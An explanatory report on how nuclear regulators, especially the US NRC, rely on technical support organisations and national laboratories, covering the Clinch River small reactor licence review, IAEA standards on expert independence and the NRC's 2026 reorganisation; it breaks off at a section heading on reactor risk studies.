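# Technical support organisations and national laboratories behind nuclear regulators

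## What do outside experts do for a nuclear regulator?

A nuclear regulator is the public authority that licenses and inspects nuclear installations and decides whether they may operate. The company that wants to build or run a reactor (the applicant, and later the operator) writes the argument that the plant will be safe enough, and the regulator assesses whether that argument holds. This requires specialists in metals, fluid flow, earthquakes, fuel chemistry and many other fields. A technical support organisation (TSO) is a body that supplies a regulator with such assessments, whether it is part of the regulator or separate from it.

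Countries organise this expert support differently, and some have changed their approach. Japan merged its expert body into the regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and France did much the same in 2025. The United States relies on its national laboratories, most of which belong to the Department of Energy (DOE). Governments that want to test AI systems now face a similar problem, since there too the company that built the system knows it best.

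### Cooling, decay heat and severe accidents

A power reactor uses heat from nuclear fuel to turn water into steam. Uranium nuclei in the fuel split, each split sets off others, and the fuel rods get hot. Water flowing past the rods carries the heat away. In a boiling water reactor, the steam goes straight from the reactor vessel to the turbine. In a pressurised water reactor, the more common type, the water in the vessel stays liquid and heats a second circuit, where steam forms.

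Control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay, which the operator cannot stop. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts this decay heat at 6 to 7% of full power just after shutdown and below 1% within a day. In a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is still 30 megawatts, which must be removed while the turbine is stopped and the grid may be down. The heat usually ends up in the sea, a lake or a river. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks this water supply too, and *Ultimate Heat Sink*, a chapter of its review plan, covers the supply's size and type.

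If cooling fails for long enough, the water around the fuel boils away. The metal tubes that hold the fuel overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts. An accident that badly damages the core is called a severe accident. How much radioactivity escapes depends largely on the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. At Fukushima, the running reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power supplies that cooling depended on, and three cores melted.

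### One licence application, step by step

In May 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company, asked the NRC for permission to build a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The reactor, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, is a small boiling water design that would make 300 megawatts of electricity from 870 megawatts of heat. It would still give off 50 to 60 megawatts of heat just after shutdown, by Touran's percentages.

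An application of this kind starts with a safety case, the applicant's documented argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe enough. TVA's was a preliminary safety analysis report. The NRC staff's *Safety Analyses* explains that the report sorts possible events by frequency. Events expected more often than once in 100 years of operation must stay within the strictest limits. Those expected between once in 100 and once in 100,000 years are design-basis accidents, which the plant must withstand, and rarer events get a separate analysis. For each group, the applicant picks the worst cases and calculates what would happen. For example, the pipe break that would strain the containment most gave a calculated peak pressure of about 322 kilopascals above atmospheric, against a design pressure of 414. Under NRC guidance, the margin should be at least 10% at this stage, and TVA's was more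 than 20%.

Two computer codes, run one after the other, produced the 322-kilopascal figure. TRACG calculates how much steam and water would escape from the reactor vessel, and GOTHIC uses that result to calculate the pressure and temperature in the containment. The vendor submitted this method to the NRC for approval in September 2020, well before the Clinch River application. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the staff audited the supporting calculations from January to December 2021, and the vendor answered their formal questions in five letters. The NRC approved the method in 2022.

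The regulator then questions the application itself. The NRC staff compared TVA's results with those in the approved method report and found that some did not match. In the method report, a break in a feedwater pipe produced a peak pressure 93 kilopascals below that of a steam pipe break, but in TVA's report the gap was only 16. For small breaks, the containment pressure peaked after about 50 minutes in the method report, whereas in TVA's it rose slowly for more than 60 hours to a lower maximum. The NRC's *Engineered Safety Features* records that the staff could not explain these differences because they could neither audit the input files for the two codes nor run their own calculations. When asked, TVA replied that it had assumed more water in the feedwater pipes, which would flash to steam and raise the pressure, and that the small breaks in its report were 19 millimetres across, compared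 with 25 in the earlier report. The staff accepted both explanations for the construction permit only, and will audit the underlying calculations when TVA applies to operate the plant.

The reviewers lacked a confirmatory analysis here, which is a calculation or test made for the regulator to check the applicant's result independently. They had one for this reactor earlier, when NRC staff reviewing the method ran the problem on TRACE, a code the agency developed. The NRC does these checks selectively, and under its *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a guide for reviewers, a branch chief should approve each one. Typical reasons are a novel design feature or an applicant's departure from a method the NRC already accepts. Staff should recalculate a sample of cases, and they should not base a finding on their own numbers alone. The burden of proof stays with the applicant, so if the two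 results differ significantly, staff put a formal question to the applicant and base their conclusion on what it then files.

The next step is a written technical conclusion. In countries with a separate TSO, this is the expert opinion, which informs the regulator's decision but does not bind it. In the American case, there were two documents, both from June 2026. NRC staff completed their safety evaluation, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that must by law review every such application, sent a letter to the chairman. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026) supported the permit and listed matters to settle before operation. One concerns decay heat. When valves cut the BWRX-300 off from its turbine, steam flows into heat exchangers called isolation condensers. These transfer the heat to pools inside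 the reactor building, and the water returns to the vessel without pumps. The committee thought it highly unlikely that all three condensers would fail together. But it pointed out that Fukushima's Unit 1 had lost all of its isolation condenser function through an interaction that nobody had examined, and TVA said that its application to operate the reactor would describe a backup.

The commissioners, who make the decision, held a public hearing in August and approved construction on 29 September 2026, 14 months after the review formally began, as the agency announced in *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). TVA still needs an operating licence before it can load fuel. According to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026), the review was projected to require about 16,500 staff hours, or eight to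 nine years of one person's full-time work, plus about $1.4 million for contractors.

### Why the regulator knows less than the applicant

Eight or nine person-years is very little compared with the work a vendor puts into a reactor design. The vendor's engineers chose every dimension and know which alternatives they rejected. The vendor also owns TRACG, and the public versions of the safety documents leave out commercially sensitive details. At Clinch River, several of the engineering records shown to the reviewers were labelled for a different project, the BWRX-300 under construction at Darlington in Ontario, and the reviewers had to get TVA to confirm in writing that the design was the same.

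The dependence can extend to the regulator's own tools. The NRC keeps its own risk models for the plants it oversees so that it doesn't have to rely on the operators' models. But in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models*, Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018) report that the success criteria in the NRC's models (roughly, which equipment has to work, and how soon, to prevent core damage) come largely from the industry. All three worked for the NRC and wrote the paper to check those criteria by calculation.

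A regulator could narrow the gap by hiring more people, but some of what it needs, such as computer codes, is expensive to maintain. Codes must be checked against experiments before they can be trusted. TRACG, for example, has been compared with tests of single phenomena, components and whole systems, and with data from full-scale plants. Such evidence can fail to cover a new design or fuel. The NRC expects smaller data sets for new fuels, and therefore larger uncertainty, which is why it wants to be able to run its own calculations. Data are also limited for natural circulation, the pumpless flow on which the BWRX-300 relies, because few such reactors have operated. The ACRS wants tests on the first plant to provide the missing data.

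Some experiments need a reactor. TVA proposes to argue that fuel rods survive for a while after the water on their surface has turned to an insulating layer of steam. The NRC staff reviewed evidence on this point from hundreds of rods in test reactors in Britain, Canada, Norway and the United States. No regulator would build a test reactor to answer a question that comes up once in a decade or two.

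People are the harder case, I would say, were it not that the evidence is thinner.

 

A regulator may need a specialist in one narrow subject for three months and then not again for years, and a specialist without work loses the skill or leaves. World Nuclear News' *Belgium committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA* reports that an international review team named competence and funding as the Belgian regulator's main challenge, because the country's nuclear policy keeps shifting.

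### Four kinds of work

Most of the work outside experts do for a regulator is reviewing applicants' documents. They compare the documents with the rules and with earlier cases, then write questions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee does this for the NRC on criticality safety, which means making sure that fuel in storage or transport cannot start a chain reaction. ORNL staff also train the NRC's reviewers in the subject.

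Running calculations is a separate skill. It requires a working code, someone who knows where the code stops being reliable, and enough plant data to build a model. The Clinch River reviewers had the skill and a code but could not run the calculations because they lacked the input data.

Research has to start years before anyone needs the results. A regulator that waited for an application would have to rely on the applicant's data or delay the licence. The NRC has an office dedicated to research, which develops codes, collects test data and studies how materials age. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Research*, the office also manages more than 100 international agreements with 35 countries.

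In an emergency, experts have only hours to estimate the state of the plant, how much radioactivity may escape, where the wind will carry it and what doses people would receive. They give advice but do not order evacuations. FANC (2026), the Belgian nuclear regulator, describes giving this advice to the federal crisis authorities, who decide whether people should leave, stay indoors or take iodine tablets.

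### Who employs the experts

A regulator can employ its own experts. The NRC's licensing office does so on a large scale. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation* lists branches for electrical systems, structures, floods and earthquakes, fuel, containments, fire risk and corrosion, among others.

A regulator can also turn to a separate public institute with its own management and budget, as France did with IRSN until the end of 2024. Belgium's expert body, Bel V, has closer ties to the regulator because it is the regulator's subsidiary. According to the European Nuclear Society (ENS), Bel V took over the checks at large nuclear installations from a private inspection organisation in 2008. It has its own board of directors, and a contract with the regulator sets out its tasks and how the regulator supervises them (Bel V, 2024).

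A regulator can also buy the work from laboratories and firms, job by job or over many years, as the NRC does with Oak Ridge. Large regulators combine these arrangements. At the NRC, staff write the safety evaluation, the research office maintains the codes, and laboratories and contractors fill in where the staff lack time or experience. The NRC also shares work with regulators abroad, and reviewed the BWRX-300 containment method jointly with the CNSC, the Canadian regulator.

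### Independent of whom?

People often call an expert body independent without adding of whom, and there are at least three answers.

Ties to the operator or the reactor's vendor can influence an outside expert's advice. An engineer who advises the regulator on a reactor and hopes for a later contract from its vendor has a reason to be lenient. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who know a subject well have usually learned it by working for someone in the industry.

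Outside experts may also have ties to the part of government that promotes nuclear power. Until 1975, a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated it. Congress split the two jobs, but the Department of Energy inherited both the laboratories and the promotional role. So when the NRC hires Oak Ridge, the laboratory belongs to the department that promotes nuclear power, even though the laboratory itself may have no stake in TVA's permit.

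The last is the official who makes the decision, and who answers for schedules and budgets as well as safety. When the NRC granted the Clinch River permit, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "Four months ahead of schedule is what the new NRC looks like." Reviewers on the regulator's staff can be fully independent of the operator and the energy ministry and still work for an official who wants an answer by a certain date. The ACRS has some protection against this because the law requires it to report on each application and requires the report to be public, except for classified material. Bel V has its own board, but its parent is the regulator it advises.

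## What do international standards ask of a regulator's experts?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, publishes the closest thing to common international rules on how regulators should use experts. Its statute commits it both to spreading the use of atomic energy and to setting safety standards, two jobs that governments should keep separate under the IAEA's own standards. It does not license reactors and cannot overrule a national regulator.

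### Which rules bind governments

Two treaties, the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, require their member states to keep the regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear technology. GSG-12, the IAEA's guide to organising and staffing a regulator, notes that two voluntary codes of conduct affirm the same principle for research reactors and radioactive sources.

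The IAEA's standards include requirements and guides. GSR Part 1, which covers a country's safety laws, government and regulator, sets requirements and uses the word "shall", but it binds states only in projects they carry out with the IAEA's help, unless they have written it into their own law. GSG-12 is a guide, so it uses "should" and recommends ways to meet the requirements.

The IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018), usually called TECDOC-1835, is the most detailed text on expert bodies but has the least authority. It carries a notice that its views are those of its contributors, who included TSOs, and not necessarily those of the agency. GSG-12 replaced a separate IAEA guide on outside experts from 2013 and covers most of that subject in a nine-page appendix.

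### Advice does not shift responsibility

Under Requirement 20 of GSR Part 1, a regulator must obtain outside advice where necessary, "but this shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities". The regulator therefore remains responsible for a plant's licence even if it relied on an expert body's mistaken calculation when granting it.

Under GSG-12, the regulator should approve any contact between its experts and the operator, and a member of the regulator's staff should supervise it, because the operator could mistake an expert's remark for an official demand. The regulator should also keep records of the advice it received and how it dealt with disagreements among specialists. Once the work is finished, the regulator decides whether to use the advice.

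The standards also call for advisers to have some independence from the regulator they serve. If the regulator sets up a dedicated support organisation, GSR Part 1 requires clear limits on how far it may control and direct that organisation's work. Under GSG-12, staff who supervise outside experts should not push them towards a particular answer.

GSR Part 1 requires the regulator itself to be free from political and economic pressure, including pressure from other government departments. The IAEA concedes in GSG-12 that this independence cannot be absolute, since every regulator works within its country's laws and budget. Under the safeguards GSG-12 recommends, operators' fees may help pay for the regulator, but its budget should not depend on fines, because that would give it a reason to find violations. Departments that promote nuclear power should not approve the budget. GSR Part 1 also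 makes the government responsible for arrangements that let both the regulator and its support organisations build and keep their expertise.

### The intelligent customer

The IAEA wants a regulator to be an "intelligent customer" because a regulator cannot properly take responsibility for advice it does not understand. Its own staff should know enough to spot a problem, decide whether outside experts should work on it, supervise them, and evaluate what they deliver.

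Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an ageing reactor vessel could crack. Its staff have to define the question (which weld, what temperatures, how many more years of operation) and choose experts with suitable tools. When the report arrives, they need to check whether the assumed temperatures match the plant and whether the conclusion follows from the calculation, but they do not need to be able to write the computer code.

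Reading a safety case takes much the same knowledge, as when the NRC's reviewers spotted the mismatched pressure figures at Clinch River.

Under GSG-12, outside experts should be at least as well qualified as the regulator's staff who do similar work, and a regulator may permanently outsource activities that are complex, specialised or infrequent. Its own staff are least able to tell good advice from bad in those subjects. The guide partly addresses this by asking experts to document their reasoning well enough for the regulator to judge its quality, and by allowing the regulator to seek a second opinion. But if the two opinions conflict, the regulator still has to work out which is right.

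The IAEA also treats competence as a condition of independence, and I think rightly.

 Staff who cannot follow a technical argument have little choice but to accept it, whoever makes it.

### Inside or outside the regulator

TECDOC-1835 distinguishes two types of TSO. An internal TSO is a unit of the regulator, with examples from the United States, Canada and Japan. An external TSO is a separate legal entity that mainly serves the regulator under a formal arrangement, as in Belgium, Finland, Germany and, until 2025, France.

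An internal TSO is available without tenders or contracts and knows how the regulator works. But it has no competitors, so it must take special care to keep its knowledge current. It often gets help from laboratories and universities as well. An external TSO takes no direct part in the regulator's decisions. Research is usually a large part of its work, which makes it more expensive but helps it train new experts and cope when demand rises.

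These bodies differ greatly in size. According to the IAEA document, France's IRSN had a larger budget and more staff in 2015 than the other five bodies below combined. This was partly because IRSN had a wider remit, which included advising the health and labour ministries on radiation protection.

| Body | Country | Type | Budget (million euros) | Permanent TSO staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSN | France | External | 280 | 1,624 |
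| GRS | Germany | External | 60 | 350 |
| Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center | China | External | 25 | 630 |
| CNSC Technical Support Branch | Canada | Internal | 24 | 280 |
| VTT | Finland | External | 20 | 200 |
| Bel V | Belgium | External | 12 | 80 |

TECDOC-1835 favours running a TSO as an independent organisation, "rather than fully controlled by a regulatory body", so that it can set its own research goals and look for emerging problems. A unit inside a regulator can hardly meet that description, yet the same document counts such units as TSOs. The recommendation comes partly from organisations with an interest in their own autonomy. Requirement 20 leaves the choice of model to each country.

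### Values and conflicts of interest

TECDOC-1835 asks TSOs for scientific integrity, impartiality and consistent judgements, and for enough initiative to explore problems before they become urgent. It also says a TSO should record differing expert opinions, including any failure to agree, and identify gaps in current knowledge, but still give the regulator a definite conclusion.

GSR Part 1 requires arrangements to prevent conflicts of interest. If only an organisation with a potential conflict can supply the advice, the regulator must monitor the request and assess the advice carefully. GSG-12 lists situations that may create a conflict, such as financial ties to the industry or work for a vendor on a closely related issue, even abroad. It also lists belonging to an organisation that promotes nuclear technology, as Oak Ridge does. The guide does not forbid a regulator to use such a laboratory,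 but the regulator should document how it manages the conflict.

Some TSOs work for both regulators and operators. Under the IAEA document, they should not use the same analyses, people, equipment or tools for both. A TSO that helps a regulator review a new plant may not take part in the applicant's licensing work, and nobody may review their own work. The rules on equipment and tools are looser. If no equally reliable alternative exists, a TSO may use the same computer code for both clients, as long as different people run it independently. This protects against a biased analyst, but any error in the code would affect both teams' work.

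### The TSO Forum, the conferences and ETSON

TSOs from different countries began working on a common view of their role at an IAEA conference in Aix-en-Provence in 2007. The next conference, in Tokyo in October 2010, focused on cooperation, according to the IAEA's *Challenges Faced by Technical and Scientific Support Organizations*. The Russian expert body SEC NRS writes in *TSOF* that participants in Tokyo called for a forum that would meet between conferences. The IAEA set up the TSO Forum that year, and a steering committee followed in 2012, according to Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute (2019).

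Further conferences took place in Beijing in 2014, Brussels in 2018 and Vienna in December 2024. The IAEA's *Summary of the International Conference on Enhancing Nuclear Safety and Security* reports that the Vienna meeting drew 370 participants from 87 countries. By then, the Forum had 31 members from 26 countries.

The Forum's members helped the IAEA write TECDOC-1835. The IAEA also worked with international experts on TOSCA, a method countries use to assess their own technical support. Staff answer a questionnaire, a chart shows the strengths and gaps, and a national workshop discusses the results. South Africa, Norway, Ghana and Armenia have held such workshops. Armenia held its workshop to draw up an action plan for its Nuclear and Radiation Safety Centre. The Forum's steering committee tested an improved web version of TOSCA at its 21st meeting in April 2025 (ASNR, 2025). At the same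 meeting, ASNR, France's new regulator, explained where the former IRSN now fits within ASNR.

European TSOs have an association, the European Technical Safety Organisations Network (ETSON). It has published a position paper on research needs for existing reactor types, and it worked with the IAEA on the Vienna conference. Its junior staff programme brings together young engineers and researchers from different countries, and it gives annual awards for papers they write in teams. An IRSN team won first prize in Vienna less than a month before IRSN ceased to be a separate institute.

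Such networks let experts compare methods, train one another and pool scarce skills, but they cannot certify that a member is independent. Governments nominate the Forum's members, according to the IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organization Forum (TSOF)*. The IAEA's *TSOF Members*, which still lists IRSN, also lists the Canadian and Pakistani regulators and the laboratories of AECL, the state company that developed Canada's reactors. TOSCA cannot certify independence either, because it measures capability and countries use it to assess themselves.

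Help for countries new to nuclear power shows why it is hard to judge an expert body's independence only by whether it belongs to the vendor. SEC NRS has assisted regulators in Belarus, Turkey and Bangladesh, which all bought Russian reactors. South Korea's expert body, KINS, helped the regulator of the United Arab Emirates, which bought Korean ones. Neither body belongs to the vendor, and their help is valuable because they know the vendor's designs well. But GSG-12 says regulators should look for conflicts of interest, including national and commercial ones, and a new regulator may have few specialists of its own who could detect a bias.

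Outside reviews are a stronger check than self-assessment. The IAEA sends teams to review national regulators at their governments' request, and participants at the Vienna conference wanted these reviews to consider what TSOs contribute. Participants in one session also suggested that the IAEA write a safety guide on developing TSOs, which would carry more weight than TECDOC-1835.

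## How does the US regulator use the national laboratories?

The NRC relies on the national laboratories, which contractors run for the DOE, for much of its research. When the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, the laboratories went first to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the DOE in 1977.

Section 205 of the same act created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 5845*, the commissioners appoint the office's director, who recommends the research that licensing requires. Congress also limited this work. According to GAO's *Development of Interagency Relationships in the Regulation of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (1976), a review by Congress's auditors, the NRC was to have an independent ability to develop and analyse technical information, but it was not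 to build its own laboratories or duplicate ERDA's research. The NRC's own research was to be solely confirmatory, testing whether the safety principles behind a technology held, while ERDA developed the technology.

The two agencies first had to make this work in Idaho, where ERDA was building the loss-of-fluid test facility (LOFT), a reactor for staging accidents in which cooling water escapes. The NRC wanted LOFT's measurements to check the computer codes that predict such accidents. An agreement of August 1975 let the NRC design the experiments directly with ERDA's contractor and gave it technical control of them. But ERDA still reviewed the facility's safety and could check whether the NRC's plans would draw staff away from ERDA's own projects. The NRC's negotiator told GAO's auditors that ERDA had the advantage in all such talks because it managed the facilities. GAO found that the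 agencies had no set procedure for resolving disagreements, and warned that this could delay the research or change its cost and aims.

A general memorandum of 24 February 1978 between the NRC and the DOE set the policy for research across all the laboratories. Under draft NRC procedures, found in the same file as Shapaker's *Franklin Research Center (FRC) Performance Evaluation* (1980), an NRC office wrote a statement of work, the laboratory replied with a proposal, and a DOE field office accepted the order. Each NRC office also estimated what it would need from each laboratory over the next five years, so that the DOE could plan. Agreements signed in 2019 cite a newer memorandum, from November 1998, but the steps are much the same. The NRC had 186 active agreements with the laboratories in July 2009, according to the *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories*.

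### What each laboratory supplies

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which mainly works on nuclear weapons, is the NRC's chief source of knowledge about severe accidents. Pickering (2014), in *Nuclear Energy Related Capabilities at Sandia National Laboratories*, writes that the NRC turned to Sandia after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and again after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Pickering attributes this to Sandia's experience with weapons safety and its lack of conflicts of interest, though this is the laboratory's own account.

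Sandia develops two computer codes for the NRC that analysts run in sequence. MELCOR models an accident inside the plant as the core heats up and melts, hydrogen forms, and radioactive material escapes from the fuel. MACCS starts from the release to the atmosphere and calculates where the wind carries the material, what doses people receive, and the resulting illness and economic loss. Some of the physics comes from experiments at Sandia, in which staff melted reactor fuel, set off steam explosions, and heated model reactor vessels until the bottom failed.

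The NRC's *Interagency Agreement* (2019) with Sandia let the agency order up to $60.3 million of work between July 2019 and March 2024, or about $13 million a year. Besides doing research, Sandia's staff could review licence applications, join inspections and testify as experts in court, but they could not set NRC policy or make regulatory decisions. Before placing an order, the NRC had to show through market research that only a DOE laboratory could do the job, because the laboratories may not compete directly with private firms. An official of the DOE's nuclear weapons agency also had to approve each order.

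Oak Ridge develops SCALE, a set of codes that track neutrons and radiation through fuel and shielding. Reviewers use it to assess criticality safety and to calculate which radioactive substances a core contains, a required input for MELCOR. The laboratory also studies how years of neutron bombardment make reactor vessel steel brittle.

Idaho National Laboratory wrote RELAP5, which calculates how water and steam move through a reactor's pipes during an accident. The laboratory also maintains SAPHIRE, the program that runs the NRC's own risk models of operating plants. These models, called probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), estimate how often chains of failures would lead to an accident and how much harm would follow.

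The other three main laboratories have narrower roles. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state, developed the NRC's computer codes that calculate the temperature and swelling of fuel rods, and it studies how reliably ultrasound finds cracks in welds. Argonne, near Chicago, tests how metals crack in hot reactor water. Brookhaven, on Long Island, helped write the NRC's guidance on control rooms and operator error, and it houses the centre that maintains the standard American library of nuclear data.

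### From a question to a published report

An agreement on nuclear data shows how the NRC buys research. Nuclear data are the measured probabilities that a neutron will split an atom, be absorbed by it or bounce off it, and they differ for every isotope and neutron speed. Decades of experience have tested the data that matter for water-cooled reactors. By 2019 the NRC was talking to companies that wanted to cool reactors with gas, liquid metal or molten salt, and its staff had learned of gaps in the data for those designs. The staff feared that predictions of how these reactors behave could be much less certain than any the agency had dealt with before.

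The NRC's *Interagency Agreement* (2019) with Oak Ridge divided the work into four phases. The laboratory would first identify the data that most affect the chain reaction in each type of reactor, and then assess how uncertain those data are. In the third phase, it would look for experiments that could test the data, and two NRC staff members would then spend two days at Oak Ridge to review the work and give direction. Finally, the laboratory would calculate how the uncertainties affect quantities that matter for safety, such as the shutdown margin, which measures how far the control rods keep the reactor from sustaining a chain reaction.

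The agreement capped the cost at $418,000. The NRC committed $100,000 of this at the start, and Oak Ridge could stop work if that ran out before the NRC added more. A named NRC official gave all technical direction and confirmed it in writing. Oak Ridge had to report progress, spending and staff hours every month and get the NRC's approval before replacing key people.

The timetable was optimistic, because the agreement ran for just over 12 months but the deadlines for its deliverables added up to more than 18. In 2020 Oak Ridge published reports that match the subjects of the first and third phases, *Key Nuclear Data Impacting Reactivity in Advanced Reactors* and Bostelmann, Walker and colleagues' *Relevant Advanced Reactor Benchmarks for Nuclear Data Assessment*. Oak Ridge completed the final manuscript in August 2021, and the NRC published it in March 2022, two and a half years after the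 work began.

The final report, *Nuclear Data Assessment for Advanced Reactors* (Bostelmann, Ilas and colleagues, 2022), covers six types of reactor. The team ran its calculations on six test cases, three from real experiments and three that exist only as computer models. For molten salt reactors, some data on how slow neutrons scatter did not exist. In every fast-neutron reactor studied, poor knowledge of how neutrons lose energy when they hit uranium-238 was a significant source of error. The team also found that two editions of the standard data library differed enough, even for isotopes as familiar as uranium-235, to change the calculated behaviour of the chain reaction. There were too few measurements to tell which edition was better.

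This lets an NRC reviewer ask an applicant specific questions, such as which edition it used and whether its safety margins cover the difference. Closing the gaps would still take new measurements, and the NRC has no laboratory of its own to make them.

The contract also gave Oak Ridge a way to publish work the NRC disputed. Oak Ridge had to send the NRC any paper from the project at least 60 days before releasing it. If the NRC objected, the dispute would go up through the managers on both sides and then to the laboratory's ombudsman. If that failed, the NRC could refuse to publish the work in its own series, but Oak Ridge could still issue it as a laboratory report, provided it left out the name of the NRC office and stated that the views were not the agency's. These steps supply what GAO had found missing in 1976. They protect the laboratory's findings from suppression more than they protect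 its income, because the NRC also decides when a report is acceptable and whether to place the next order.

### When both sides' codes share an ancestor

The laboratories also supply tools to the companies that the NRC regulates. NuScale Power designed a small pressurised water reactor and simulates accidents in it with the NRELAP5 code. According to the NRC's *Order for Supplies or Services* (2022), this code derives from RELAP5-3D, Idaho National Laboratory's later version of RELAP5. The NRC placed the order to get help reviewing the revised accident analysis methods that NuScale was about to submit after changing its design.

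The help came from a contractor and could cost up to about $510,000. The contractor would first judge whether NuScale's reports were complete enough to review, then join an audit of the company's supporting documents. It would draft the NRC's formal questions and recommend where a confirmatory analysis was needed. After running the calculations that the NRC agreed to, it would assess NuScale's answers and, if necessary, draft a second round of questions. It would also prepare slides for the NRC staff to present to the ACRS, the outside panel that reviews applications. NRC staff would comment on the drafts and decide what to accept.

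A confirmatory analysis for this reactor could start with a pipe break. NuScale's reactor vessel stands inside a steel containment vessel, which sits in a pool of water. Steam from the break fills the containment, condenses on its cold wall and collects at the bottom. Valves then open so the water can flow back to the core without pumps. The reviewer builds a model of the vessels, valves and pool from NuScale's drawings and picks a break size. The code then calculates the pressure in the containment and the depth of water above the fuel over time. The results depend heavily on how fast the steam condenses, since this limits the pressure and determines how much water is available to return to the core.

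The reviewer then compares the results with NuScale's. If the water level stays well above the fuel in NuScale's calculation but falls close to it in the reviewer's, one of them has made a mistake or an unjustified assumption. To find the cause, the reviewer can question NuScale and also rerun the case, changing one assumption at a time.

Agreement between the NRC's results and a vendor's is harder to interpret when their codes have a common origin. The NRC's main code for such work, TRACE, merges four older codes, including RELAP5, from which NRELAP5 also derives. The Clinch River reactor raises the same issue, because TRACE and the vendor's TRACG both derive partly from TRAC, a 1970s code.

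If the true peak pressure is T, NuScale's code gives T + s + a and the reviewer's gives T + s + n, where s is an error both codes inherited, a is the error NuScale added and n is the error the reviewer added. The results differ by a − n, which doesn't include s, so they can agree closely even if s is large.

Such a comparison is still useful. Many errors in these calculations come from the code's users, who choose how to divide the plant into sections, when a valve opens and, as at Clinch River, how much water a pipe holds. A separate analyst with a separate model can catch such errors even when using the same code. Old codes also have the advantage that many users have tested them against many experiments and know where they fail. The versions also now differ, because NuScale modified its code for its own design and the NRC rewrote much of the code it merged.

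Only measurements can expose an inherited error. LOFT was built to provide them for large conventional reactors, but a small reactor that cools itself without pumps needs its own tests. NuScale's main test facility, an electrically heated scale model at Oregon State University, was built for the company's programme. When the applicant also supplies the data, an independent check must examine how the experiment was designed, whether its scale distorts the result, and which tests the applicant left out of the comparison.

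The overlap may grow with newer reactors. In its 2019 agreement with Sandia, the NRC expected to check designs that are not cooled by water partly with codes based on MOOSE, a simulation framework from Idaho. A DOE programme paid for these codes. Kairos Power, which is building a test reactor in Tennessee, has based its own fuel code on one of them, Bison. Sharing codes saves the NRC from writing a separate one for every kind of coolant. But DOE, which promotes these reactors, also decides which improvements to the shared codes to fund and which experiments to test them with.

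### The 2026 reorganisation

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reorganise to process applications faster and promote the adoption of new technology. The agency published its plan in April 2026. *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls it the NRC's most significant reorganisation since 1987. A new Office of Advanced Reactors brings together most of the people who license new designs, including engineers and scientists. Another new office runs inspections of operating reactors.

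The research office becomes a support office outside the agency's main lines of work and takes over technical training. The NRC plans to "right-size" its research programme and draw more on related work, including DOE work at the national laboratories. Section 205 created the office, so the NRC cannot abolish it without a change in the law. But as Morgan Lewis points out, that section gives the commissioners wide latitude over what the office studies, so a much smaller programme could be legal.

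The NRC's *Changes Ahead* gives efficiency as the reason for the changes and cites the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress asked for faster licensing. Putting licensing and inspection under one manager for each type of work should make it clearer who is accountable and improve coordination from the start of a project. There is also a reasonable case for using more of the DOE's research, because Congress told the NRC in 1974 not to duplicate it, and the laboratories' experts are often the same people whichever agency pays. NEI Magazine reported that the two agencies agreed in October 2019 to share expertise and computing resources. *DOE, NRC update MOU on responsibilities for new nuclear projects* (Rorie, 2025) reports that they updated the agreement in autumn 2025.

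The NRC could lose its ability to choose research questions. The DOE pays for research that helps reactors get built. This may include excellent safety work, but it is less likely to include an experiment designed mainly to test whether an applicant's preferred assumption is wrong. The Oak Ridge study began because NRC staff noticed a gap and had $418,000 to spend on it.

Spotting such gaps takes experienced staff, and the NRC is losing them. *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that more people than usual are leaving, and that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026, "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", and said that interns and fellows would replace them. These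 figures and remarks concern the whole agency, but the research office had its own gaps in leadership before the reorganisation. An NRC staff list shows that the division in charge of accident codes had an acting director, an acting deputy and at least three acting branch chiefs.

Senators at the hearing asked whether the cuts and the push for speed could lead the NRC to skip steps. The agency says its reviews remain independent, and repeated this in October when it issued a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from DOE and military reactor projects.

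The most detailed questions came in a letter of 18 September 2026 from Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write the NRC's budget (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They supported an efficient regulator but doubted that the agency had studied the combined effect of so many changes, which they counted as 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They asked for the staff hours spent on each rulemaking, every formal dissent by NRC staff with management's reply, and a list of any reviews or inspections that the agency had postponed or narrowed to make time for the work. They gave the NRC 15 days to answer.

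## What did the laboratories' reactor risk studies find, and did they hold up?

The national laboratories have also helped the US regulator estimate how likely a serious reactor accident is and how much harm it would do. These studies changed which failures the NRC worries about. Critics accused the studies' sponsors of wanting an advertisement for nuclear power.

### How a risk assessment works

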